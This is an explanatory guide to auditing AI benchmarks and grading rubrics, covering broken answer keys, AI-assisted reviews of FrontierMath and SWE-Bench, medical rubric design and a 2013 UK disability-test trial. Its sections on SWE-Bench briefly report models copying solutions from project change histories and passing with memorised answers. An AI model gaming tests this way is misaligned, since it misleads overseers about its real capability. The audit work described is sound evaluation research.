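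An auditor can test a consensus among models by asking the question again with documents that support a different answer. In *Unanimously Wrong*, this changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong consensus answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the models to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 answers. A consensus that changes under this test is probably a shared mistake, but the test misses most shared mistakes, so a person still has to read the question.

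### Statistics for spotting bad items

Exam boards have long checked whether the pupils who do best overall also do best on each question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) applies the same idea to AI models. One of its measures is the item-total correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if models with higher total scores are more likely to get the item right, and negative if they are less likely to. The table gives an invented example with five models.

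| Model's total score | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | +0.87 |
| Item with a wrong key | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | −0.87 |
| Item that every model fails | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | None |

The check assumes that one ability explains all the results. In the simplest version of this assumption, known as the Rasch model, the formula is:

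chance that model *i* gets item *j* right = σ(θ*ᵢ* − z*ⱼ*)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Truong and colleagues prove that if a model's total score contains all the information the test provides about its ability, this formula must hold and every item must correlate positively with the total. A clearly negative correlation suggests a faulty item, but it can also mean that the benchmark mixes unrelated skills. For example, a sound chemistry question might look faulty in a test made up mostly of law questions.

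Truong and colleagues tried their statistics on 997 questions from GSM8K, the school maths benchmark. Human reviewers had already labelled 88 of these invalid. An expert working down the ranked list would have found invalid questions much faster than with either of two simpler methods. But invalid questions quickly became rarer further down the list, and no single statistic flagged all 88. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions the method flagged.

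The last row of the table shows a case the method misses. If the key is wrong and every model gives the right answer, every model fails the item. Strong and weak models then score the same, so a correlation can't reveal the error. Comparing the models' answers with the key catches this case, which is a good reason to run both screens.

### AI reviewers and the errors in FrontierMath

An AI model can also review each item directly by working out its own answer and checking the wording and the answer key. Truong and colleagues had a model write a short reason for each suspected fault, so the experts only had to check its reasoning.

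In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had an AI reviewer check questions from four medical benchmarks without seeing the tested models' answers. After a second look, the reviewer still objected to 65 of the 107 questions that all 12 models had missed. It classed only 18 of the 65 as having a wrong answer key, 22 as having a second defensible answer, 24 as ambiguous and one as outdated. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released these suspected defects for clinicians to check.

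FrontierMath is the clearest case of AI reviewers finding errors that people had missed. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark, second reviews of a random sample suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting. Epoch AI later used an estimate of 7%, and in October 2025 it used 10% as a cautious figure. On 11 May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a version with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), it described the errors as "small but critical".

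The early estimates were probably low because a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and nearly as long to check properly. Someone who only reads through a finished solution can miss a mistake in a plausible argument. The random selection in 2024 didn't help, because the estimate still depended on reviewers finding the errors in the sample.

The underestimate affected Epoch AI's conclusions about the models. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the problems in the three lower difficulty tiers. Epoch AI estimated that repeated attempts would not take this above 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and concluded that about another 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. The audit later changed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers, or 43%. Many of the problems that had looked too hard may instead have had wrong answers in the answer key.

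### Human review of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can do real programming work. Each task describes a change to an existing program, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports the results of an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the hidden tests and the models' attempts. These tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests, read the surrounding code and investigated why models had failed, repeating this several times for each task before a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task.

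| | AI agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all tasks whose main fault was tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation of it. It sorted the faults into four types: tests that require details the instructions never mention, instructions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space where the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

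OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the fault categories that the agents had assigned. The Decoder describes this as the two sides agreeing in 74% of cases, but the figure does not measure how often they agreed on whether a task was broken.

The engineers first formed a view from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution, and only then could they open the AI analysis or the records of models' attempts. This order was well designed, because if they had started with the analysis or the records, they might have looked for reasons to excuse a model they admired or to confirm the AI's conclusions.

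Even so, the reviewers received only tasks that had already failed a screen, and reviewers who know this are more likely to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without identifying them, would reduce this effect. Some faults are in the marking and show up only in the models' responses, so reviewers have to read those too. The operator can still remove the models' names and include both passing and failing responses.

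OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence cases for further investigation. Other auditors can do the same and publish how the votes split, because a task that all five reviewers call broken is safer to remove than one that splits them three to two. Some disputes will remain unresolved, like the six that Yue and Vance could not settle. The operator can list the disputed items as uncertain and report scores with and without them.

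### Repairing or removing an item

| Fault | Repair | Work needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key, one defensible answer | Correct the key | Re-mark stored responses |
| Two defensible answers | Accept both, or rewrite the question | Re-mark, or run the models again |
| Ambiguous or misleading wording | Rewrite the question | Run the models again |
| Hidden test too strict | Loosen the test | Re-run it on stored code |
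| Hidden test checks too little | Add checks | Re-run it on stored code |
| Models have memorised the answer | Replace the item | Run the models on the new item |

Removing an item is quicker than repairing it, but it can change what the benchmark measures. Epoch AI removed fewer than 2% of the problems in FrontierMath's three lower tiers but 14% of those in the hardest tier (7 of 50), probably because the hardest problems are also the hardest to repair. Removing every faulty item from such a test would leave it easier on average. Each repair should be checked by someone who didn't make it, since a rewritten question can contain a new mistake.

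### What broken items do to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of a benchmark's items is broken. A model gets a share *p* of the sound items right and receives credit on a share *g* of the broken ones. Its score is then:

observed score = (1 − *e*)*p* + *eg*

If 42% of the items are broken, and a model solves 80% of the sound ones but gets no credit on the rest, it scores 0.58 × 0.8, or 46%. A perfect model would score 58%. A 10-point difference between two models on the sound items would shrink to 5.8 points on the full test. If a score of 60% on a test of dangerous capabilities triggered extra safeguards, the first model would not trigger them, even though it solves 80% of the sound items. FrontierMath's errors probably lowered scores less than this, because a model can still get credit for an ambiguous problem by guessing what its author meant.

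Models often get credit on broken items. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70% unless it also passed some broken ones, and it would have to pass about a third of them to reach 80.3%. Tests that check too little would allow this by accepting incomplete work. The Decoder reports that some models also copied the correct solution from a project's change history.

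Errors can even reverse a ranking if models differ in how much credit they get on broken items. Suppose again that 42% of a benchmark's items are broken. Model A solves 80% of the sound items and none of the broken ones, so it scores 46%. Model B solves only 70% of the sound items but has memorised the stored answers to 30% of the broken ones, so it scores 53% and ranks above the better model.

The formula is more useful before auditors label the items, when a regulator has only an estimate of *e* and wants to know whether to trust a result near the pass mark. After labelling, the operator can report results on the sound items alone, so nobody needs the formula to correct a score.

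### The items nobody reads

Both counts of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are minimums. The reviewers closely examined the 286 tasks that the filter flagged but not the other 445, so the counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed. Every audit in which people review only flagged items has the same limitation.

Auditors can estimate the maximum number of faults left among the unflagged items by checking a random sample of them. Suppose engineers read 60 of the 445 tasks and find nothing wrong. If a share *x* of the unflagged tasks were broken, the chance of drawing 60 sound ones would be about (1 − *x*)⁶⁰. That chance falls to one in 20 when *x* is about 5%. The auditors could therefore say, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 5% of the unflagged tasks, or about 22, are broken. Adding 22 to the engineers' count would bring it to 271, or 37% of the benchmark.

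Dividing 3 by the number of items read is a quick version of the same calculation, but it works only if the reviewers find no faults. If they found two in the 60, the best estimate would be 15 broken tasks among the 445, and the upper limit would be about 45. The auditors should decide in advance how many faults in the sample would make them read everything.

Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews. Reviewing a sample of 60 unflagged tasks the same way would have added 300 reviews, about a fifth more work, and reviewing all 445 would have added 2,225.

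Nananukul and Kejriwal took such a sample. Their AI reviewer read 60 questions chosen at random from those that all 12 models had answered correctly, and flagged none. The result is reassuring about questions of that kind, but it covers only errors that the reviewer can recognise. If the reviewer notices half of all errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 10% instead of 5%. Auditors can measure the share it notices by putting wrong answers in the keys of, say, 20 sound items, mixing these in with the others, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

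### Auditing only what models fail

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, still contained faulty tasks after a careful human review. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers examine 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. In February 2026 it re-examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the faults they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never gave. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the instructions described only one.

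The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where broken tasks are bound to be common. Those 82 broken tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a minimum for the whole benchmark because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

Another problem with auditing only failures is that it can raise a model's score but not lower it. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 on a test, and auditors find that 8 of its 20 failed answers were right. They raise the score to 88. But if 5 of its 80 passes were undeserved, the true score is 83, and the auditors miss those 5 because they didn't check the passes.

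Contamination makes this worse, because a model that has memorised the solution can pass a broken task, which makes the task look sound. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

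Auditors can correct for this bias by also reading a random sample of passes. Passes by weak models on hard items are especially worth reading because they often indicate a leaked answer or a test that checks too little.

### Auditors with a stake in the ranking

The choice of failures to examine can also favour one developer. Suppose that models A and B each lose 5 points to wrong keys, on different items. An audit of A's failures alone restores A's 5 points but not B's, so the new ranking is unfair even though every correction is accurate.

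OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit based on its own model's failures. It also had something to gain from withdrawing SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's programming agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, had scored 31 points on that test and 64 to 84 on others. There are still good reasons to accept the findings. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro only months earlier and had created SWE-bench Verified itself, so both audits embarrassed the company. It also published examples that any programmer can check. But a developer decides which benchmarks to audit and when, and it has little reason to look for faults in a test where it leads.

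Outsiders have also audited OpenAI's own benchmarks. On 18 February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench. It tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit security flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Its answer key lists 120 flaws from 40 earlier security audits. Less than two weeks later, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reported that at least four of the flaws labelled high severity were not real.

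One of the four supposed attacks relied on a subtraction that goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number, but the version of the programming language used automatically cancels the transaction when this happens. In another, an attacker was supposed to cancel the same order twice and collect two refunds, but the first cancellation erases the owner's address, which blocks the second. Errors like these reward models for false alarms and penalise them for correctly reporting nothing.

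OpenZeppelin also noted that most of the listed flaws came from public reports from 2024 and 2025, which the leading models had probably seen in training, so it checked only the audits from after August 2025. It does not say how many flaws it checked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the four invalid ones.

OpenZeppelin sells security audits and is developing AI security tools, so it benefits if people doubt how well AI agents do on a rival's test. This interest matters less here than it would in a dispute about weights, because anyone with the right skills can test whether the attacks work. OpenZeppelin wants every flaw in such a benchmark to come with a working demonstration, and a fixed procedure for reconsidering disputed flaws.

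Developers can contribute a great deal to an audit because they have the models, the computing power and records of thousands of attempts. They can supply lists of suspect items, provided that an independent reviewer combines lists from several developers, adds a random sample of passing attempts, and makes the final decision on each item. The reviewer should publish the evidence for every change, unless the items have to stay secret, and report how the changes affect each developer's score. If nearly all the corrections from a developer's list help that developer, the reviewer should examine a new random sample before anyone relies on the revised ranking.

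## Rewriting a rubric and testing it against the old one

A rubric is harder to correct than an answer key, which reviewers can usually fix by finding the right answer. A rubric's weights depend partly on values, and graders read the same words differently. One doctor accepts "get help if it gets worse" as telling the patient when to seek care, while another wants the advice to say what "worse" means and whom to call.

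In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build tests for language models. They found that people need criteria to grade responses but discover their criteria by grading, which they called criteria drift. A rubric written before anyone has read many responses will probably need changes, and early marks may reflect a different standard from later ones. Reviewers can draft the rubric using one batch of responses, finalize the wording, and then test it on a second batch that the writers have not seen.

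### Splitting compound criteria

Some criteria combine several requirements. Suppose a 6-point criterion about an infected cut lists three warning signs (fever, spreading redness and pus), and a response mentions only fever.

| Wording of the criterion | Points as one criterion | Points as three criteria worth 2 each |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions at least one of the signs | 6 | 2 |
| Mentions all of the signs | 0 | 2 |

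*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) measured this effect on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria written by doctors. Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into equal parts and had the same model judge regrade the same responses. Scores fell by 8 to 16 points in conversations with an "at least one of" criterion and rose by about 19 points in those with a criterion that required all of the parts. A judge that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction.

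Over the whole benchmark, the effects partly cancelled out. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' average scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the judge, but did not change their ranking. That is reassuring if the scores are used to rank models, but a shift of 3 points can still put a model below a pass mark.

On MentalHealthBench, a similar test of mental health conversations, splitting mostly raised scores. More than half of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties, which apply in full if a response does any one of the listed things. Splitting such a penalty reduces the deduction for each harmful statement, so a reviewer who splits criteria for tidiness could inadvertently make the scoring more lenient on dangerous answers.

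Some bundled criteria don't need splitting. If a criterion asks for paracetamol or ibuprofen, naming both may be no better than naming one. Dixit and Hosseini leave the decision about whether to split to clinicians. Reviewers can ask clinicians whether a response that meets two parts is better than a response that meets one, and split the criterion only if it is.

Models can list suspect criteria, but they are poor at making the final decision. Five model judges each classed between 11.4% and 29.6% of the HealthBench Professional criteria as bundled, and they barely agreed on which ones. The same models agreed closely on whether a response met a criterion, so criticising a rubric seems to be harder for them than applying it.

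### Defining terms

If a criterion asks for a "clear" explanation, each grader has to decide what counts as clear. A better criterion names something the grader can look for, such as at least one symptom and how soon to act on it.

Better wording can only remove some of the disagreement between graders, though. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 doctors on whether responses met the benchmark's criteria. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between criteria explained at most 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed, and a doctor's specialty had no detectable effect. Most of the disagreement was specific to the individual case, and it was most common when a response was neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

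The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, but no higher than usual when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Reviewers may therefore gain more by adding a patient's age or medication to the question than by rewording the criterion, although missing or ambiguous information also explained only about 3% of the variation.

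*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model marks for school essays and for responses to instructions. Agreement tended to rise when the model received representative examples and more context, and to fall as rubrics became more complex. But on one set of essays, the edited rubric raised GPT-4o's agreement with humans about organisation from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowered Llama 3.1's from 0.55 to 0.53. Both models are now old, so reviewers should repeat the comparison with the judge they plan to use.

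One way to look for unclear criteria without using experts' time is to ask several model judges to mark the same responses, then rewrite whatever they disagree about. Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five judges on three benchmarks in *Agreement Without Alignment*. On one, a set of news summaries, rewriting the contested clauses raised agreement between the judges from 0.58 to 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect. But the judges came no closer to human experts, and on HealthBench the method improved neither agreement between the judges nor agreement with experts. The judges had probably settled on a shared reading that differed from the experts', so a rewrite needs to be checked against human marks.

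### Errors that no criterion covers

A response can meet every criterion in a rubric and still contain a dangerous mistake. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *When Rubrics Fail* by taking answers to medical questions and introducing one error into each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of 117 pairs of original and altered answers, and in about 80% of their verdicts they judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

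On all three benchmarks in the study, the most common result was a tie between the original answer and the faulty one. With ties counted as half, HealthBench's rubrics scored the original higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. HealthBench Professional did little better than guessing. It has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven in HealthBench, so fewer of its criteria concern the fact that the error changed. Wrong doses were among the errors the rubrics caught least often, although clinicians agreed that these errors mattered.

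Criteria that ask a grader to check a specific fact work best, but nobody can list every possible error in advance. Farrow and colleagues also tried a program that searches for evidence for each claim. In 88.7% of the 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, it picked out the planted error as a claim to check, and it found most of those claims unsupported. It also rejected claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those may have been real mistakes, but with so many possible false alarms, the program can't be used on its own to deduct points.

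Reviewers can test a draft rubric by adding one serious error to each of twenty good responses and checking whether the scores drop. If they don't, the reviewers need another criterion or a separate check of the facts.

### Setting the weights

A criterion's real weight depends on the other criteria in its conversation as well as its own points. HealthBench allows −10 to +10 points per criterion, and, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has. A criterion worth 5 points therefore determines half the score in a conversation with 10 positive points, but only a tenth in one with 50. Two criteria that reward the same advice also unintentionally double its weight.

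The treatment of negative scores also affects the result. HealthBench averages the scores of all conversations and then raises a negative average to zero. LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark, limits each case's score to a minimum of zero before averaging. Suppose one answer scores 100% and another, which gives harmful advice, scores −50%. The average is 25% under HealthBench's method and 50% under LiveMedBench's, because the harmful answer then counts as zero, the same as a useless one.

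Reviewers can check proposed weights by showing a panel pairs of responses and asking which response in each pair they would rather give to the patient. In the burn example, the original weights put answer A, which mentioned only running water, ahead of answer B, which added advice about doctors but also suggested ice. If most of the panel prefers B, either the penalty for ice is too heavy or the advice about doctors is worth too little. Reviewers can use half of the pairs to adjust the weights and the other half to test them. If the panel remains divided, reviewers should publish the results under each set of weights that has serious support.

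### Setting the pass mark

Exam boards often set pass marks with the Angoff method, named after William Angoff, an American psychologist who described it in 1971. A panel of experts first agrees on a description of a candidate who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every expert estimates the chance that such a candidate would answer correctly. Each expert's estimates are added up, and the average of these totals is the pass mark. The experts usually then discuss their estimates, see how real candidates did, and revise their estimates.

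For a rubric, the experts can describe a response that is only just acceptable and estimate how likely it is to meet each criterion. The table shows invented estimates for the burn rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Chance of meeting it | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the burn under running water | +5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| Say when to see a doctor | +3 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Recommend ice | −4 | 10% | −0.4 |

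The total is 5.9 out of 8, or 74%. Repeating this for every question and averaging the results gives a pass mark for the benchmark. If the reviewers then double the weight of the advice about doctors, the same estimates give 7.7 out of 11, or 70%. They therefore have to recalculate the pass mark whenever the weights change.

Experts find it hard to imagine a borderline case, and different panels set different marks. If ten experts' marks have a standard deviation of 8 points, a second panel of ten could easily set a mark 4 or 5 points away. The central value judgement also depends on how "just acceptable" is described, and the experts do not have to consider whether it is worse to pass a bad system or fail a good one.

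### Measuring grader agreement

Raw agreement between graders can be misleading when most responses meet most criteria. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, doctors marked a criterion as met 77% of the time. Two graders who each marked criteria as met at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²). Real pairs of doctors agreed on about 78%, only about 13 percentage points more than chance, which gives a kappa of just under 0.4.

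A model judge can match experts fairly well when the criteria are specific. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, had two experts and three model judges mark the same 101 tasks. Kappa was 0.589 between the experts and 0.535 to 0.605 between the models and the experts. Models match people less well when the criteria are vaguer. On a set of questions about culture, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other when marking task quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective rubrics.

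Model judges may also be consistently stricter than people. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three models agreed with human experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts thought a response had failed a criterion, but less often when the experts thought it had met one, probably because the models gave less credit for partly meeting a criterion. Uniform strictness may not change a ranking, but it makes a pass mark set by human graders too hard to reach. Reviewers need to set the pass mark using the grader that will apply it, or measure the difference between the graders and adjust the mark.

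### When a different judge changes the ranking

The choice of judge can alter results even in mathematics, where people rarely dispute what counts as correct. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, January 2026) introduced Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of a set of 4,428 Olympiad problems. The researchers had five leading models of the time answer 4,181 of the problems. They marked every answer with both Omni-Judge, which the original benchmark's creators had trained for the purpose, and GPT-5 mini, a small general model.

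Switching the judge from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini changed the models' ranking and put Gemini 3 Pro first. The judges differed most on the hardest quarter of the problems, where one model scored 12 points lower under Omni-Judge and another about 4 points higher.

Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Leaving aside faults in the problems and answer keys, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mainly because it failed to recognise the same answer written in a different form. It rejected one answer that differed from the key only in how far GPT-5 had simplified a fraction. GPT-5's total score was nearly the same under both judges, so Omni-Judge's mistakes for and against it must have roughly cancelled out, and comparing totals would have missed almost all of them.

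GPT-5 mini was the better judge, but it wasn't reliable enough to serve as the standard. When a problem relied on a missing picture, GPT-5 sometimes replied that it lacked the information to answer. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 of these sensible replies as wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 of them as wrong. Comparing judges can't reveal errors that both make, so reviewers should also have experts mark a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree.

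Ballon and colleagues recommend treating the questions, the model and the judge as a single unit. A reviewer who changes the rubric and the judge together therefore can't tell which change moved the scores. It is better to mark the same responses with the old and new rubrics under one judge, then repeat the comparison with the other judge.

### The 2013 trial of two disability tests

Comparing an old rubric with a new one still requires a standard for deciding which is better. The UK government tried to create one in 2013, when it tested the Work Capability Assessment (WCA) against an alternative set of criteria. Malcolm Harrington, an independent reviewer, had asked for better descriptors, and nine charities, including Mind, Mencap and Parkinson's UK, drafted the alternative with officials.

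Both tests had a pass mark of 15 points, but the alternative covered 19 activities and the WCA covered 17. The alternative also took account of how often a person had each difficulty, which matters for conditions that come and go. For example, some difficulty finding the way around unfamiliar places scored 0 points if it was occasional, 3 if frequent and 6 if present most of the time.

The trial in DWP's *Evidence Based Review of the Work Capability Assessment* (2013) recruited 600 people who were attending a normal assessment at two centres in the north of England. One health professional carried out the assessment while another observed. The observer then interviewed the claimant again using a topic guide and scored both tests.

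To provide a standard, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recruited 90 volunteers with experience in healthcare or employment support. Panels of three read each claimant's file, without the descriptor choices, and decided whether the person was fit for work. About half of the files went to more than one panel, and 560 claimants had complete data.

| | WCA | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who scored 15 or more, and so counted as unfit for work | 20% | 44% |
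| Agreement with the expert panels | 77% | 65% |
| Internal consistency (maximum 1) | .94 | .67 |

DWP concluded that the WCA had performed better and was an accurate indicator of work capability compared with expert opinion.

### How good is 77% agreement?

The panels found limited capability for work in 30% of their file reviews, so a test that classed everyone as fit for work would have agreed with them about 70% of the time. The WCA's agreement rate of 77% is only 7 points higher, and the alternative's 65% is lower.

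Agreement treats both kinds of mistake as equal, so it helps to separate them. Sensitivity is the share of people unfit for work whom a test identifies as unfit, and specificity is the share of fit people it identifies as fit. The summary figures are enough to estimate both. Out of 100 claimants, the panels consider 30 unfit and 70 fit. Let *a* be the number the WCA correctly finds unfit and *b* the number it wrongly finds unfit:

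*a* + *b* = 20

*a* + (70 − *b*) = 77

These give *a* = 13.5 and *b* = 6.5. The WCA's sensitivity is 13.5/30, or 45%, and its specificity is 63.5/70, or 91%. The same steps for the alternative, with 44 and 65 in place of 20 and 77, give 65% for both.

The alternative would wrongly refuse 6 fewer claimants in every 100 (10.5 instead of 16.5) and wrongly accept 18 more (24.5 instead of 6.5). It is the better test if wrongly refusing one claimant is worse than wrongly accepting three.

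DWP's full results support this estimate. According to the report's web page, DWP's *Work Capability Assessment* (2013), officials replaced the document in July 2014 after finding transposed figures in the table of accuracy measures. The revised text still misstates the alternative's sensitivity as 89%, while the counts and the corrected table give 72.2%.

| | WCA | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Unfit claimants wrongly refused (of 126) | 70 | 35 |
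| Fit claimants wrongly accepted (of 434) | 58 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 44.4% | 72.2% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 63.1% |

The alternative halved the wrongful refusals, at the price of 102 more wrongful acceptances. The break-even point is 102/35, or about 2.9.

These counts include only 126 unfit claimants out of 560, or 22.5%, because DWP used a different rule here. It averaged the panel members' 0-to-10 ratings and counted an average of 5 or more as fit, although it had told panels to use 4 to 6 for borderline cases. Under this rule, the WCA matched the panels in 432 cases, while declaring everybody fit would have matched them in 434.

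The WCA was still more useful than declaring everybody fit, because it identified 56 people who were not. Which policy is best depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes:

| Wrongful acceptances that one wrongful refusal counts for | Policy with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1 | Refuse everybody |
| About 1 to 2.9 | WCA |
| About 2.9 to 7.8 | Alternative |
| More than about 7.8 | Accept everybody |

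DWP never stated which of these rows it assumed. By reporting agreement as the main measure of accuracy, it in effect weighted the two mistakes equally, which is almost exactly the weighting at which the WCA stops being better than refusing everybody. Losing an income probably harms a sick person more than paying one claimant too many harms the public, but whether the harm is 2 or 5 times as great is a political question.

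The trial also tested each set of criteria at only one pass mark. DWP acknowledged that different scoring could make the WCA more sensitive. A stricter pass mark could also have made the alternative more specific. About 20% of claimants scored 30 or more on the alternative, and the same share scored 15 or more on the WCA. Comparing the tests at those two marks would have shown which better identified the right people, but DWP did not publish the panels' verdicts by score.

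### The consistency figure

DWP's other argument was that the WCA had high internal consistency, with a Cronbach's alpha of .94. Alpha is high when people who score on one activity tend to score on the others too, so it can be high even for a test that is consistently wrong. A high alpha is also an odd goal for a disability test, since somebody who can't hold a pen may walk perfectly well, and a single severe limitation is enough for 15 points.

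In the published scores, at least four of the 600 people have the maximum on each of the WCA's 17 activities, from reaching to continence to learning simple tasks. This is surprising because the trial left out the most severe cases. Five people scored 15 for navigating on the WCA but only one did on the alternative, even though the same professional scored both. If the same four people had the maximum on every activity, perhaps because of how somebody filled in a form, they would account for roughly 70% of the variation in total scores that an alpha of .94 implies. The report doesn't include the individual records needed to check this.

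DWP had collected better evidence of consistency. Two more health professionals rescored 250 of the cases from the paperwork, using both tests. But the report's chapter on consistency gives only alpha, not how often these graders agreed.

### Limits, objections and the government's reply

Officials at DWP designed the trial of their own department's test and analysed the results, although an independent steering group under Harrington oversaw the work. The health professionals worked for Atos, which carried out the real assessments. They knew the WCA well but were new to the alternative, which nobody had piloted.

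DWP left out people with the most severe limitations because the two tests differed mainly in how they treated everybody else. This sensibly focused the comparison on the difference, but it also removed the claimants whom panels would most easily have recognised as unfit. With fewer unfit people in the sample, a test that refuses most claimants agrees with the panels more often.

Charles Shepherd, a doctor who had helped draft the alternative on behalf of people with ME (also called chronic fatigue syndrome), published the charities' main objections within days. In *Report on the Evidence-Based Review*, Shepherd (2013) complained that the panels never met the claimants and had no clear definition of fitness for work, and that some fluctuating conditions were rare or missing in the sample. Almost a fifth of the claimants had back pain and about a tenth had asthma, both of which often fluctuate.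 But only 21 had ME or fibromyalgia, and DWP had made no special effort to recruit people with Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis, although it had done so for some other conditions.

Shepherd's most serious objection was that the panels assumed help that claimants might never get. In 83% of the reviews that found a claimant fit, the panel also thought the person would need adjustments, such as flexible hours or a support worker. Some panels doubted that claimants would get the support they needed. If many of these people could not have worked in practice, the standard favoured the stricter test.

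A few such cases could reverse the main result. The WCA agreed with the panels on 67 more claimants than the alternative did. Changing a claimant from "fit" to "unfit" narrows that gap by two if only the alternative had accepted them. If the panels were wrong about 34 such people, fewer than one in twelve of those they considered fit, the alternative would have had the higher agreement.

DWP had six specialists check the panels' work on 28 cases, and they rated 62% of the panels' appraisals at least 3 out of 5 for appropriateness. In one case, two panels had declared a woman with Crohn's disease fit for work as long as she was near a toilet. The specialist could hardly imagine a job she could do, given how urgently she needed to reach a toilet. DWP had chosen the 28 cases partly because opinions on them varied, so the panels probably did better on the rest, but the check doesn't rule out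 34 mistakes.

The report conceded that DWP could not validate the panels' standard scientifically and that the lack of a pilot might have affected the results. It also said that the trial measured health-related capability, not whether a claimant could find a job. In its formal reply, reproduced in Disability Rights UK's *Govt response to WCA fourth review*, the government said that the WCA is valid relative to expert opinion and agreed that the next independent review should evaluate the trial. That reply does not answer the objection about adjustments, which is to the expert opinion itself.

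ME Association's *Charities express deep unease about Government response to proposed improvements* (2014) reports that a committee of MPs welcomed the trial as a step forward but found that flaws in its design "limit its value as a comparative test". That verdict is fair, since the trial gave no good reason to think that the WCA was more accurate but didn't establish that the alternative was better.

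### The same trial for an AI rubric

The basic design, with two sets of criteria applied to the same cases and a separate panel of experts, would work well for an AI rubric. It would also be cheaper, because no interviews are needed and any number of graders can mark the same response.

Reviewers would pilot the new rubric, then finalize its wording. They would collect responses from several developers' models, including some plainly dangerous responses and some with planted errors. One group of graders would mark all the responses with the old rubric and another group would use the new one, so that no grader's first verdict affects a second. If the grader is a model, the same model should apply both rubrics, in separate sessions.

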